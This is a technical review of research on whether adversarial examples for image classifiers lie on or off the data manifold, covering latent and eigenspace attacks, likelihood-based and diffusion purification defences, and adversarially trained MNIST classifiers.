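*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) proposes a formal framework that separates two questions: how much of the data on the manifold lies within a given distance of the decision boundary, and whether a particular attack can reach the boundary through the surrounding space. The framework is structural and gives no numerical limit for digits.

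Another line of theory does not require the classifier to make errors on clean data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) considers images as points in a cube, with one dimension per pixel, and counts any change in the network's answer as a successful attack. If the network assigns a class less than half of the cube, the probability that a random image of that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance ε is at least

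1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the class's highest probability density, scaled so that images spread evenly over the cube have a density of 1.

For a perturbation long enough to open a loop (ε = 4), the subtracted term is U times about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, but U is enormous for digits. An MNIST image has 108 pixels around its edge. If these were never brighter than 0.5 in any image of the class, U would be at least 2¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10³². The bound would then be far below zero and therefore uninformative.

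*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) uses this weakness to show that a robust classifier can exist if each class occupies a small enough region and the regions are far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that classes of colour images do occupy tiny volumes, which shrink as the resolution increases. The bound is therefore uninformative for these images too, yet attacks needed a smaller average change per pixel at higher resolutions.

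The whole perturbation can still become longer. For one undefended network on pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel fell by a factor of 10 as image width increased from 64 to 400 pixels, but the number of pixels rose by a factor of 39, so the total L2 length roughly doubled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

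## Attacks confined to an estimated manifold

On the two spheres, an attack can stay exactly on the manifold because the manifold has a simple equation. The manifolds of photographs and handwriting have no known equation, so an on-manifold attack has to use an estimate of the manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used two such estimates to study how much of networks' weakness comes from on-manifold adversarial examples. They report that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Their measurements suggest that on-manifold weakness is widespread, but they don't suggest that ordinary attacks depend on it.

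### Two ways to confine an attack

The latent attack follows the scheme that Stutz and colleagues used on letters and digits. It looks for a code z′, close to the image's own code, whose decoded image has the highest loss:

max ℓ( f(G(z′)), y ) subject to ‖z′ − I(x)‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, I is the encoder, G is the decoder, f is the classifier, ℓ is its loss and y is the correct label. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the encoder and decoder also receive y, which is meant to keep an altered 8 an 8. The formula limits how much the code can change, but not how much the pixels can change.

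The eigenspace attack does limit the pixels. It starts from the training images with label y and finds the principal directions in which they vary, which are the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. The rows of a matrix A are the eigenvectors with the most variance, and the perturbation has to be a mixture of them:

max ℓ( f(x + AᵀΔz), y ) subject to ‖Δz‖₂ ≤ ε

The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the length of Δz equals the L2 length of the perturbation. For the off-manifold comparison, Xiao and colleagues used the eigenvectors with the least variance. Their eigenvectors are the same for every image of a class, whereas Shamir and colleagues' tangent directions differ from image to image.

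### Latent attacks compared with pixel attacks

The table gives the accuracy of networks with three kinds of training, under ordinary PGD and under PGD on the latent code.

| Dataset | Training images | Clean accuracy | Under ordinary PGD | Under latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Ordinary PGD examples | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent PGD examples | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
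| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary PGD examples | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR10 | Latent PGD examples | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary PGD examples | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet | Latent PGD examples | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |

For ordinary networks, the claim that on-manifold attacks are stronger is false on MNIST, and the difference on CIFAR10 is only two percentage points in their favor. On ImageNet, both kinds of attack succeed almost every time. Which attack is stronger can also depend on the number of gradient steps. With one step instead of 40, the on-manifold attack was stronger on MNIST, leaving 42.37% accuracy compared with 47.38% for the other attack.

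The budgets make even these comparisons hard to interpret. On MNIST, the budget was 0.3 per pixel in image space and 1 in a latent space of ten numbers. Training pushes the codes of this kind of model towards a standard normal distribution, in which two random codes are typically √20, or about 4.5, apart. If the budget applies to each latent number separately, the attack can move a code by up to √10, or about 3.2, which is 71% of the typical distance between two unrelated images of the same digit. On CIFAR10, with a budget of 0.1 and 128 latent numbers, the same calculation gives 7%.

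The latent attack was weaker than ordinary PGD where it could redraw most of the digit, and stronger where it could barely change the latent code. Decoder quality may explain this. Xiao and colleagues note that their CIFAR10 model produced blurred images, and a network trained on sharp photographs may misclassify a blurred one even without an attack. They do not report the network's accuracy on plain reconstructions, G(I(x)), which would control for this effect.

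The ImageNet results should suffer less from this problem because they come from an earlier method, dual manifold adversarial training, which used a more powerful generative model. A NeurIPS (2020) review of that method describes its image set, On-Manifold ImageNet, as having a known underlying manifold. The latent attack's near-total success there is the best evidence in the table that on-manifold adversarial examples exist close to most images. However, the manifold is that of a generative model, not of real photographs.

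The adversarially trained digit network kept 95.51% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 15.53% under the latent attack. The drop is less surprising given that the network was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while moving a stroke can change a pixel by 1. The result shows that training on pixel perturbations gives little protection against redrawn digits, provided that those digits are still legible. Xiao and colleagues rely on the label they gave the decoder as evidence of legibility and report no check by human readers.

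Giving the decoder the label probably also inflates the measured robustness. After training on latent PGD examples, the MNIST network correctly classified 99.66% of digits under the single-step latent attack, compared with 98.63% of clean digits. The decoder likely draws a typical 8 whenever it receives the label 8, even if the original was a scrawl, which makes the attacked digits easier to classify.

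In the table, each kind of training helps little against the other attack. Training on latent examples raised MNIST accuracy under the latent attack from 10.74% to 96.78%, but accuracy under ordinary PGD fell from 3.92% to 2.11%. Ordinary attacks work just as well after training has removed most of the errors that the latent attack can find, so they don't need on-manifold errors to succeed. Training on both kinds of example gave 95.70% under ordinary PGD and 96.03% under the latent attack, so a digit network can learn to resist both.

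### Leading and trailing eigenvectors

The eigenspace experiment is a fairer comparison because the on-manifold and off-manifold attacks have the same L2 budget and the same number of directions. CIFAR10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so there are 3,072 eigenvectors. An ordinary network's accuracy was 12% when the attack could use only the first 500 eigenvectors, 22% when it could use only the last 500, and 5.27% when it was unrestricted.

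The leading directions were thus somewhat more damaging, but the off-manifold view can rest on the number of off-manifold directions, even if the network isn't especially vulnerable along each one. If the first 500 directions are on the manifold, the other 2,572 are off it, and an ordinary attack can use all of those at once. The digit network that Shamir and colleagues attacked was about twice as sensitive to an average tangent direction as to an average normal one, yet the perturbations lay mostly in normal directions. An attack confined to the 500 directions with the least variance still fooled the CIFAR10 network on most images.

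Calling the first 500 directions "on-manifold" also overstates how closely they follow the manifold. Nearest-neighbour estimates of CIFAR10's intrinsic dimension are in the tens, so most directions in a 500-dimensional space around an image lead off the manifold. The space is also flat, so it cannot match the manifold's curvature. Suppose a class consists of 1s that lean left or right. A leading eigenvector would then have positive values along one slant and negative values along the other. Adding some of it to a left-leaning 1 would fade the stroke and draw a faint second stroke across it, moving the image off the manifold of handwritten 1s.

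For photographs, the leading eigenvectors are mostly broad changes in brightness and colour, and the last ones are mostly fine grain. The experiment may therefore show only that the network is more sensitive to smooth perturbations than to grainy ones.

The preprint's figures for the adversarially trained network appear to contain errors. It reports an accuracy of 58.74% under attacks in the last 1,000 eigenvectors and 66.43% under attacks in the first 1,000. This contradicts its conclusion that adversarial training protects less well against on-manifold attacks, so the two numbers are probably swapped. The abstract of the 2025 journal version keeps the conclusion. The preprint also reports a higher clean accuracy for the adversarially trained network (95.71%) than for the ordinary one (92.14%). This is the reverse of the usual pattern and may be another swap.

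Even if the order were corrected, the accuracies under the confined and unrestricted attacks would not be directly comparable, which is a larger problem. An unrestricted L2 attack left the adversarially trained network with 73.22% accuracy, more than either confined attack did. With equal budgets, an attack that can use every direction should do at least as well as one that can use only some of them. Either the confined attacks had a larger budget or the unrestricted attack searched badly.

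Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on perturbations within the eigenspace. Using the 100 leading eigenvectors gave the best clean accuracy on CIFAR10, 96.17%, but the training did not improve robustness to unrestricted attacks. Stutz and colleagues found similar results on letters, where on-manifold training mainly reduced ordinary errors.

Testing tangent and normal directions separately can also miss some of a network's vulnerability. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) proves that the risk from ordinary attacks can be above zero even when the risks from purely normal and purely in-manifold attacks are both zero. For example, if a tangent step of length t and a normal step of length n together lower the network's output by t × n, neither step has any effect alone.

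### What the Gaussian theorems prove

Xiao and colleagues support their experiments with theorems about artificial data whose manifold they know. The data form two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, with opposite centres and the same shape. Each principal direction has a variance λ, and if the data lie on a flat manifold of q dimensions, λ is zero in all but q directions. The model learns the centre and the variances, and its loss is high for points that are improbable under the learned distribution.

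The main result follows from a short calculation. Take a point at a typical distance, √λ, from the centre in one direction, and push it a further distance δ outwards. The loss rises by

δ/√λ + δ²/(2λ)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 0.1 when λ is 1 and 1.5 when λ is 0.01. The increase grows without bound as λ approaches zero. When the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, ordinary attacks can use directions with zero variance, so the increase in loss under the theorem is infinite.

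The increase from an on-manifold attack is finite. In the latent space, every direction has a variance of 1, and a typical code is √q from the centre. The best latent attack of length ε pushes the code straight outwards and raises the loss by about ε√q + ε²/2. (Xiao and colleagues express the increase through a penalty L on the size of the attack and give its order as q/L², but their exact formula is close to q/L for small attacks.)

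These theorems explain well why an ordinary attack would ignore the manifold. They are weaker evidence that on-manifold attacks are powerful, because the attacks make a point less typical of its own class without necessarily making it more like the other class. The equivalent in handwriting would be an oddly written 9, which a classifier might still label correctly.

The theorems also fit poorly with the eigenspace experiment. In the Gaussian model, the lowest-variance directions are the most dangerous, but on CIFAR10 the leading eigenvectors did more damage. The trained network evidently did not respond to low-variance directions as strongly as the fitted Gaussian model does.

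Two further theorems describe the effect of adversarial training. Training on ordinary adversarial examples multiplies the learned variance in each direction by

½ + 1/(Lλ) + √( ¼ + 1/(Lλ) )

With L = 10, the factor is 1.2 when λ is 1 and 13.7 when λ is 0.01, so the training mostly affects the low-variance directions. Latent training multiplies the variance in all q on-manifold directions by the same factor. Xiao and colleagues found corresponding patterns in adversarial examples for trained MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, where ordinary adversarial training increased the smallest variances and latent training increased the largest. This is modest support, because almost any perturbation spread over the whole image would increase the smallest variances the most in relative terms.

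### Tilted boundaries and low-variance directions

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) had already traced the strongest adversarial examples to directions in which the data vary little. If the 3s and the 7s are two groups of points on a table, a flat, upright wall can separate them, but so can one that leans almost level with the table, as long as it crosses the table along the same line. The leaning wall passes much closer to the points, so a small push up or down takes a point across it.

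Real data also vary a little in the vertical direction, so tilting the wall changes some labels. If the data are Gaussian with variance v across the wall and v_z vertically, tilting the wall from an angle a to an angle b away from upright changes the labels of a share

(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan b) − arctan(√(v_z/v) · tan a) ]

of the images. Tanay and Griffin give an example with v = 1 and v_z = one millionth. Tilting the wall from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. By the same geometry, it reduces a typical image's distance from the wall to about a sixth.

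They tested the idea on MNIST 3s and 7s with linear support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary. With strong regularisation, the classifier's weight vector was within about 4 degrees of the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, so an adversarial perturbation faded the strokes of one digit and added those of the other. With weak regularisation, the angle grew to about 83 degrees, the weights and so the perturbations looked like noise, and much smaller perturbations were enough to change the classification. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths of regularisation.

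The digits were the same throughout, so whether a perturbation resembles a stroke edit depends heavily on the classifier. For one regularised classifier with a 2.7% error rate, perturbations had to reach an L2 length of 4.6, more than it takes to open a loop, before 99% of the test digits were misclassified.

The weakly regularised classifiers relied on directions with little variance, but not on those with none, because a direction in which the training images never differ cannot help to fit them. By contrast, in the neural networks that Melamed and colleagues studied, the random starting weights remain in the directions with no variance. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks are vulnerable because they overfit in a similar way, but their evidence comes from linear classifiers.

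They also show that regularisation can fail when it acts on rescaled pixels. After they normalised each pixel separately, the test error fell to 1.2%. But changing pixels at the edge of the picture, outside the digit, was enough to change the label, because the rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly ever vary.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, also define off-manifold directions as those with low variance, but they attribute adversarial vulnerability to too little training rather than overfitting. Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and it has to be small enough for those with high variance. They prove for two simple linear models that the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance weights grows with the ratio of high to low variance, so if the low variance is 100 times smaller, learning takes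 roughly 100 times as long. This slow learning matters when the high-variance features of two classes overlap, because the best boundary then depends on the low-variance features.

In their experiments, networks trained only on clean images kept becoming steadily more robust long after clean accuracy had levelled off. With an optimiser that adapts its steps to the curvature of the loss, a digit network reached about 80% accuracy against PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues reported for ordinary training. The version published in 2026 again presents slow learning off the manifold as a central cause of vulnerability to attack.

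These gains need checking with attacks that don't use the gradient of the loss. After very long training, the loss on most images and its gradient are almost zero, so PGD can miss an adversarial example that is close by. Until someone rules this out, Tanay and Griffin's result is the more secure of the two, because the distance to a flat boundary can be calculated exactly.

### Manifold-based attacks in 2026

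Recent attacks use the manifold for practical purposes such as fooling networks whose internals the attacker cannot see. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that ordinary attacks transfer badly between networks because they drift off the manifold, into regions where different networks have different decision boundaries. Their method passes the attacked image through a "manifold anchoring projector" before each gradient calculation.

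By default, this projector only resizes the image. Liu and colleagues describe resizing as an approximation that takes little computation. They also tried diffusion models, some of which raised the success rate by another four to five percentage points but took more computation. When perturbations were calculated on one network and tested on 12 others, PGD succeeded in 15.24% of cases on average, and adding the projector raised this to 20.21%. Choosing a better starting perturbation without the projector raised it almost as much, to 20.04%, and using both raised it to 28.59%.

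This is evidence that smoother perturbations transfer better, but we can learn little from it about the manifold. Resizing removes fine detail whether or not the result looks like a real image. The projector also affects only the gradient calculation. The final adversarial example is the original image plus the perturbation, and the method does not project it back. The main experiments measure how often the attacks succeed, and a supplementary analysis measures how much they change the networks' internal features, but neither measures how far the adversarial image is from the manifold.

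*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) is closer to the method of Xiao and colleagues. It changes the latent code of the autoencoder that a pretrained diffusion model uses to compress images. Such an autoencoder usually represents each image with thousands of numbers so that it can reproduce fine detail. Its outputs therefore cover far more than a manifold with a few dozen dimensions, and an adversarial example among them may not be a natural image.

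Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, deal directly with the reconstruction errors that complicate Xiao and colleagues' results. Their attack decodes the original code z₀ and an altered code z, and adds only the difference between the two pictures to the original image:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀)

Blur that appears in both decoded pictures cancels out. The formula can be rearranged as x′ = G(z) + (x − G(z₀)), which is the decoded image plus the original's reconstruction error. The attacked image is therefore no farther from the decoder's outputs than the original was from its own reconstruction. By that standard, the attack stays about as close to the estimated manifold as a clean image does. A version with a good digit decoder would test on-manifold weakness better than the latent attack on MNIST.

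Khine and colleagues also favor this design because a search strictly on the manifold often finds no adversarial example within a tight norm budget. Stutz and colleagues likewise found that on-manifold examples are harder to obtain than ordinary ones. Khine and colleagues argue that using differences can double the available dimensions from k to 2k. However, z₀ is fixed for any given image, so the attack on that image still has only k numbers to vary. The benefit probably comes from removing the reconstruction error.

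In attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong class on one standard network, they report perturbations about a sixth as large as those of the best earlier methods. The attacker sees only the network's final label and has a limited number of queries, so the perturbations may be smaller because the decoder's directions are quicker to search rather than because the nearest adversarial example lies along the manifold.

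## Testing perturbations with generative models

If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, a generative model trained only on real images should assign them a low probability, and using it to move them back towards the manifold should restore the right label. If the perturbations were stroke edits, the altered images should have ordinary probabilities, and the same procedure should change little. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to build defences, so it consists largely of measurements of classifiers' accuracy under attack.

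### Low probabilities in PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested the first prediction with a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. It works through the rows in order and gives a probability for each possible value of the next pixel, based on all the earlier ones. The probability of the whole image is the product of these:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

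They gave each new image a p-value of (T + 1)/(N + 1), where T is how many of the N training images were no more probable than the new one. A value close to 0 means nearly every training image is more probable. Images from the same source as the training images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The p-values of clean CIFAR10 test images were spread almost evenly. Those of attacked images were clearly lower, although the attacks changed no pixel value by more than 8 steps on a 256-level scale. The p-values fell most under attacks that make large perturbations and less under those that search for the smallest one.

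Random noise of the same size lowered the probabilities too. Only 175 of 10,000 clean test images fell below a probability threshold that 9,874 of 10,000 noisy images fell below. Yet the classifier labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. Song and colleagues argue that networks misclassify adversarial examples because training provides few images in low-probability regions. That can't be the whole explanation, since noise also moves images into such regions but reduces accuracy only slightly.

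### Why likelihood can mislead

Small drops in log-probability add up over many pixels, so likelihood is much better at detecting speckle than at detecting stroke edits. Suppose faint speckle lowers the log-probability of each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.4 bits, or about 310 bits in total. Erasing 16 pixels of a stroke could lower the log-probability of each by 10 bits and still reduce the total by only 160 bits. A low likelihood therefore shows mainly that a perturbation has a component spread over the image, and the perturbation could also include a stroke edit.

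High likelihood is also a poor sign that an image is real. For example, if 784 independent numbers are each drawn from a standard normal distribution, their joint density is highest where all of them are zero, about 10¹⁷⁰ times as high as at a typical sample. But nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 28 from that point, because there is far more volume at that distance. The region that holds nearly all the samples is called the typical set, and the point of highest density is far outside it.

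A completely black image may have a higher likelihood than most real digit images, because black pixels surrounded by black are easy to predict. Erasing part of a stroke could raise the likelihood for the same reason. The p-value in PixelDefend would not detect this change, since an image more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly detects perturbations that lower the probability. The typicality test, used in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low.

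The problem also affects newer models. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, reports that generative models often assign unexpectedly high likelihoods to inputs unlike their training data. Kim corrected the ordering of likelihoods by adding stronger perturbations to inputs that were less similar to stored training examples. The correction worked even when the model received only noise in place of the images, so likelihoods can separate two kinds of image without depending on the images' content.

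### Moving images back to the manifold

The second prediction led to a family of defences called adversarial purification, which alter an image before the classifier labels it. According to *NAPPure* (2025), typical methods still assume that perturbed images lie off the data manifold.

PixelDefend goes through the image pixel by pixel and replaces each value with the most probable one, under a generative model, within a fixed distance of the original. On CIFAR10, this raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. The improvement that Song and colleagues emphasise, from 32% to 70%, is between two networks with different kinds of adversarial training. They warn that if the permitted distance is too large, every image turns into the generative model's most probable image.

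Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used distance instead of likelihood. Their model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short latent code z into an image. *Unifying Generative Models with Path Integrals* (2026) explains why a likelihood can be unavailable here: if a generator's outputs fill only a thin subset of pixel space, all the probability lies on that subset and no density exists. Defense-GAN therefore looks for the code that minimises

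‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the picture G(z) to the classifier in place of the image x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes. The remaining distance can also serve to detect attacks.

On MNIST, a single-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 lowered one network's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%, and Defense-GAN raised it to 98.8%. In a related test, accuracy under attack began to fall again when Defense-GAN took too many steps to search for a generator output that matched the input. Samangouei and colleagues explain that some of the adversarial noise then survives in the reconstruction. Every reconstruction is within the generator's range, so the estimated manifold includes images that retain part of the perturbation.

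Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the search with a diffusion model. Their method, DiffPure, first shrinks the image slightly and adds random noise:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

Here a is a number slightly below 1. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, which should remove the perturbation too. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that too much noise can remove the image's meaning, while too little leaves the perturbation in place. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. The proof doesn't refer to a manifold, so it applies equally to stroke edits.

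DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR10 was 70.64% under attack, with a budget of 8 steps on the 256-level scale. Later evaluations reduced this figure, as they had done for earlier defences:

- Nie and colleagues list PixelDefend at 9% on CIFAR10 under a stronger attack with the same budget.
- In their tests on photographs of faces, a GAN purifier that searches for the latent code, as Defense-GAN does, kept 10.8% accuracy.
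- Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite later estimates for DiffPure of 46.84%, 45.83% and, with its randomness controlled, 16.8%.

These failures show that a learned density approximates the manifold imperfectly. If a purifier were perfect, an attacker could exploit only the classifier's errors on the manifold. Such errors exist, but they probably can't explain a 91% failure rate when the perturbations are this small. More likely, the models assign high probability to some unnatural images or move some images towards the wrong class. The failures therefore do little to refute the off-manifold view, but they mean that the original accuracies are no longer strong evidence for it.

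The training data also don't determine a unique manifold. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, modelled a diffusion model's training as smoothing the logarithm of the density. The logarithm falls steeply away from the data, so smoothing it spreads probability along the manifold rather than outwards. When they changed the direction of the smoothing, the same training points produced samples on different manifolds. So an image can be off one learned manifold but on another that fits the data equally well.

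### Compression, randomness and geometry

Yuezhang and Wei investigated why diffusion purification gives any protection. They found that it moves attacked images further from the clean originals, which contradicts the explanation that it works by bringing them closer. On CIFAR10, the L2 distance to the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to a single pixel value rose from 0.03 to 0.32. Purification also moved images further from the originals when they contained random noise instead of an attack.

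Most of this movement comes from the purifier's random numbers. When Yuezhang and Wei purified one image repeatedly with different random numbers, the results lay about 3.28 from their common centre. When they kept the random numbers fixed and varied the image slightly, images about 1.00 from their centre ended up only 0.24 from it. They call this effect compression.

Randomness also accounts for most of the measured robustness. Accuracy under attack was 71.9% when the attack and the test used different random numbers, but 23.7% when they used the same ones. The difference reflects how hard it is to find a successful attack and is not evidence that purification removes the perturbation.

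Compression explains much of the remaining 23.7%. Yuezhang and Wei measured how much purification shrinks random noise and how large a perturbation must be to fool the classifier without purification. They used these two measurements to predict the accuracy under attack with fixed random numbers.

| Purification method | Remaining length of random noise | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
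| Denoising without random steps | 28% | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Standard noising and denoising | 23% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Denoising only | 20% | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The predictions are close, which suggests that purification shrinks attacks about as much as noise. Random noise is almost entirely normal to any low-dimensional manifold, so this is reasonable evidence that the attacks are mostly normal to the data manifold too. Accuracy was lower than predicted in two of the three cases. This could be because the attacks have a somewhat larger tangent part than noise, so purification shrinks them less.

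Yuezhang and Wei explain the compression with a Gaussian cloud of data. A step of size h towards higher density multiplies a displacement in a direction with variance σ² by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.005, a displacement keeps 99.5% of its length if the variance in its direction is 1, but only 50% if the variance is 0.01. Low-variance directions lead off the manifold, so purification mostly removes off-manifold displacements and keeps those along the manifold. For real diffusion models, however, the off-manifold directions are defined as those in which the model's correction changes fastest. The model compresses these directions most, so the result is partly true by definition.

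### What recovery shows about strokes

Even if a perfect purifier restored every label, the perturbations could still be partly on the manifold. In the digit experiment by Shamir and colleagues, the tangent parts of the perturbations looked like stroke edits but had only 8% of the effect on the outputs, so removing the normal parts should restore nearly every label. Restoring labels is evidence against the strong on-manifold view, in which the perturbation is essentially a stroke edit, but it's compatible with the weak view.

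A real purifier may also erase the stroke edit. The tangent parts were faint, with a typical L2 length of about 0.27. Suppose a diffusion purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel. Even someone who knew exactly how the digit looked with and without the edit would be wrong 29% of the time when guessing from the noisy image whether the edit was there. The purifier has only the noisy image, so it would probably draw the stroke at its usual brightness. The classifier would then give the right answer again, as it would if the perturbation had been speckle.

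A GAN can have a similar effect without adding noise. If the generator produces only firm strokes, the closest picture it can produce to an 8 with a slightly faded loop is an 8 with a complete loop. The search for the closest picture starts from random codes, so it can also stop at a digit with a different slant and thickness, which may have the right label but keep very little of the original drawing.

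If a full stroke edit erases part of a 9's loop and leaves a clear 7, a good purifier should keep the 7. Accuracy measured against the original labels would count this as a failure, even though both the purifier and the classifier had worked correctly.

A fairer test would purify three versions of each digit, with changes of equal length: one with only the tangent part of a perturbation, one with only the normal part, and one with random noise confined to the same pixels. If purification removed all three changes equally well, recovery would not indicate whether a perturbation pointed along the manifold or off it.

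### Embeddings that leave the manifold

*GeoDetect* applies a similar test to embeddings, a network's internal representations, instead of pixels. It measures how far an image's embedding lies from those of clean reference images, for example by the average distance to the ten nearest. On one version of CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, this distance separated attacked from clean images almost perfectly, scoring between 99.65 and 100 on five image sets, where 50 is chance. Attacked embeddings also lay further than clean ones from a flat surface through the clean embeddings' ten main directions.

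This is good evidence that these attacks push embeddings into unusual regions, but the attacks target the embedding directly and are designed to move it far. The theory also assumes much of its conclusion, because its attacker maximises distance with extra weight on off-manifold directions, those in which clean embeddings vary little. When the attacker took the detector into account, the nearest-neighbour score for CLIP on one set of captioned photographs fell from 99.99 to 67.82.

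A tiny change in the pixels can move an image's embedding a long way, because the network may amplify a faint pattern. Redrawing a 9 as a clear 7 changes the pixels a lot, but the new image could have an ordinary embedding for a 7. The choice of space can also reverse a finding. *GradID* (2025) notes that adversarial examples often have a higher local dimension than clean images in input space, but proposes that they have a lower one in the space of the network's gradients.

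## Digit classifiers trained to resist attack

Unlike purification, adversarial training changes the classifier itself, by training it on attacked images with their correct labels. Attacks on digit classifiers trained this way can produce recognisable stroke edits, and these are some of the best visual evidence for the on-manifold view. But the same classifiers often keep predicting the original digit after someone has really turned it into another.

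### Attacks that redraw the digit

Mądry and colleagues show a sample of digits attacked with an L2 budget of 4, about the amount needed to open a loop. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on whether adversarial training can make networks reliable, Zack Davis (2024) points out that the changes no longer look like random noise. In some of the pictures, the attack deletes part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4, and in another it deletes the middle-left of an 8 to make a 3. Davis takes this as a sign that the network recognises the same digits as people do.

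Davis also cautions that some pictures contain pixelated artefacts that mean nothing to a person, and that networks trained in this way remain vulnerable to other attacks, including some that use no gradients. Mądry and colleagues state in their caption that people would misclassify the digits too, but they did not test this with readers.

They had trained the network against an L-infinity budget of 0.3, not against L2 attacks, and this probably affects what the pictures look like. When they inspected the network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter doesn't combine neighbouring pixels. It converts each pixel's brightness x to

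max(0, αx − β)

where α and β are constants that the network has learned. With positive constants, the output is zero until the brightness exceeds β/α, so the filter ignores faint marks on a black background.

A perturbation with an L2 length of 4, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by only 0.14. If the thresholds are high enough to absorb changes of 0.3, changes this small to background pixels have no effect, and an attack has to concentrate on fewer pixels. The gradient is also zero for any pixel below all the thresholds, so PGD has no gradient to follow in the background and changes the ink and its edges instead. The thresholds may therefore explain part of the resemblance to stroke edits, but not why the attack removes the particular piece of a 9 that distinguishes it from a 7.

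### Smaller changes that PGD misses

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the same trained network with many methods and kept the shortest perturbation any of them found for each digit. The median perturbation length was 4.8 for an L2 version of PGD and 1.4 for the boundary attack, which uses only the network's final labels. A length of 1.4 is equivalent to fully flipping two pixels, far too few to open a loop.

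Schott and colleagues describe the resulting changes as clearly visible but of little meaning to people. The network can therefore fail long before an attack has redrawn the digit. PGD found the stroke edits in Mądry and colleagues' pictures, but smaller changes can also fool the network. Gilmer and colleagues' estimate of 5.0 for the average distance in this kind of network was probably much too high for the same reason, which weakens their contrast with an ordinary network.

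Schott and colleagues also built a classifier called ABS (analysis by synthesis), which has a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each model for the picture that best fits the image, then chooses the digit with the best fit after penalizing unusual latent codes.

| Median size of the smallest perturbation found | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues' network | ABS |
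|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| L0, number of pixels | 9 | 4 | 22 |
| L-infinity, largest change | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Adversarial training greatly improved resistance in the norm used for training, but hardly improved it in L2, and in L0 the network was easier to fool than an ordinary one. ABS did much better in L2 and L0. Many of the adversarial examples that fooled ABS also looked partway between the original digit and the one it mistook them for.

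The way ABS calculates its scores explains the resemblance. Apart from the penalty, its score for digit c is

−‖G_c − x‖² / (2σ²)

where x is the image, G_c is the best picture of digit c, and σ is a constant. To raise the score of digit c relative to the original digit y as quickly as possible, an attack has to move the image in the direction G_c − G_y. This adds the strokes that only the new digit has and fades those that only the old one has. The classifier's design thus makes its weakest direction a kind of stroke edit. The altered image can still leave the manifold, because halfway between two digits it contains half-faded strokes from both.

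### Aligned gradients without robustness

Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, tested whether adversarial training turns a digit network's gradient towards the manifold. To avoid estimating a curved manifold, they made a flat one by projecting the MNIST images onto 28 principal components. The digits stayed recognisable, and an ordinary network reached 92% accuracy on the projected images.

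Geyer and colleagues divided the length of the gradient by the length of its part within the flat surface. Shamir and colleagues calculated the same ratio, R, for perturbations. A lower R means closer alignment with the manifold. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 made the gradients more aligned. Geyer and colleagues then trained another network without attacks and added R to its loss as a penalty. Its gradients became slightly more aligned than those of the adversarially trained network.

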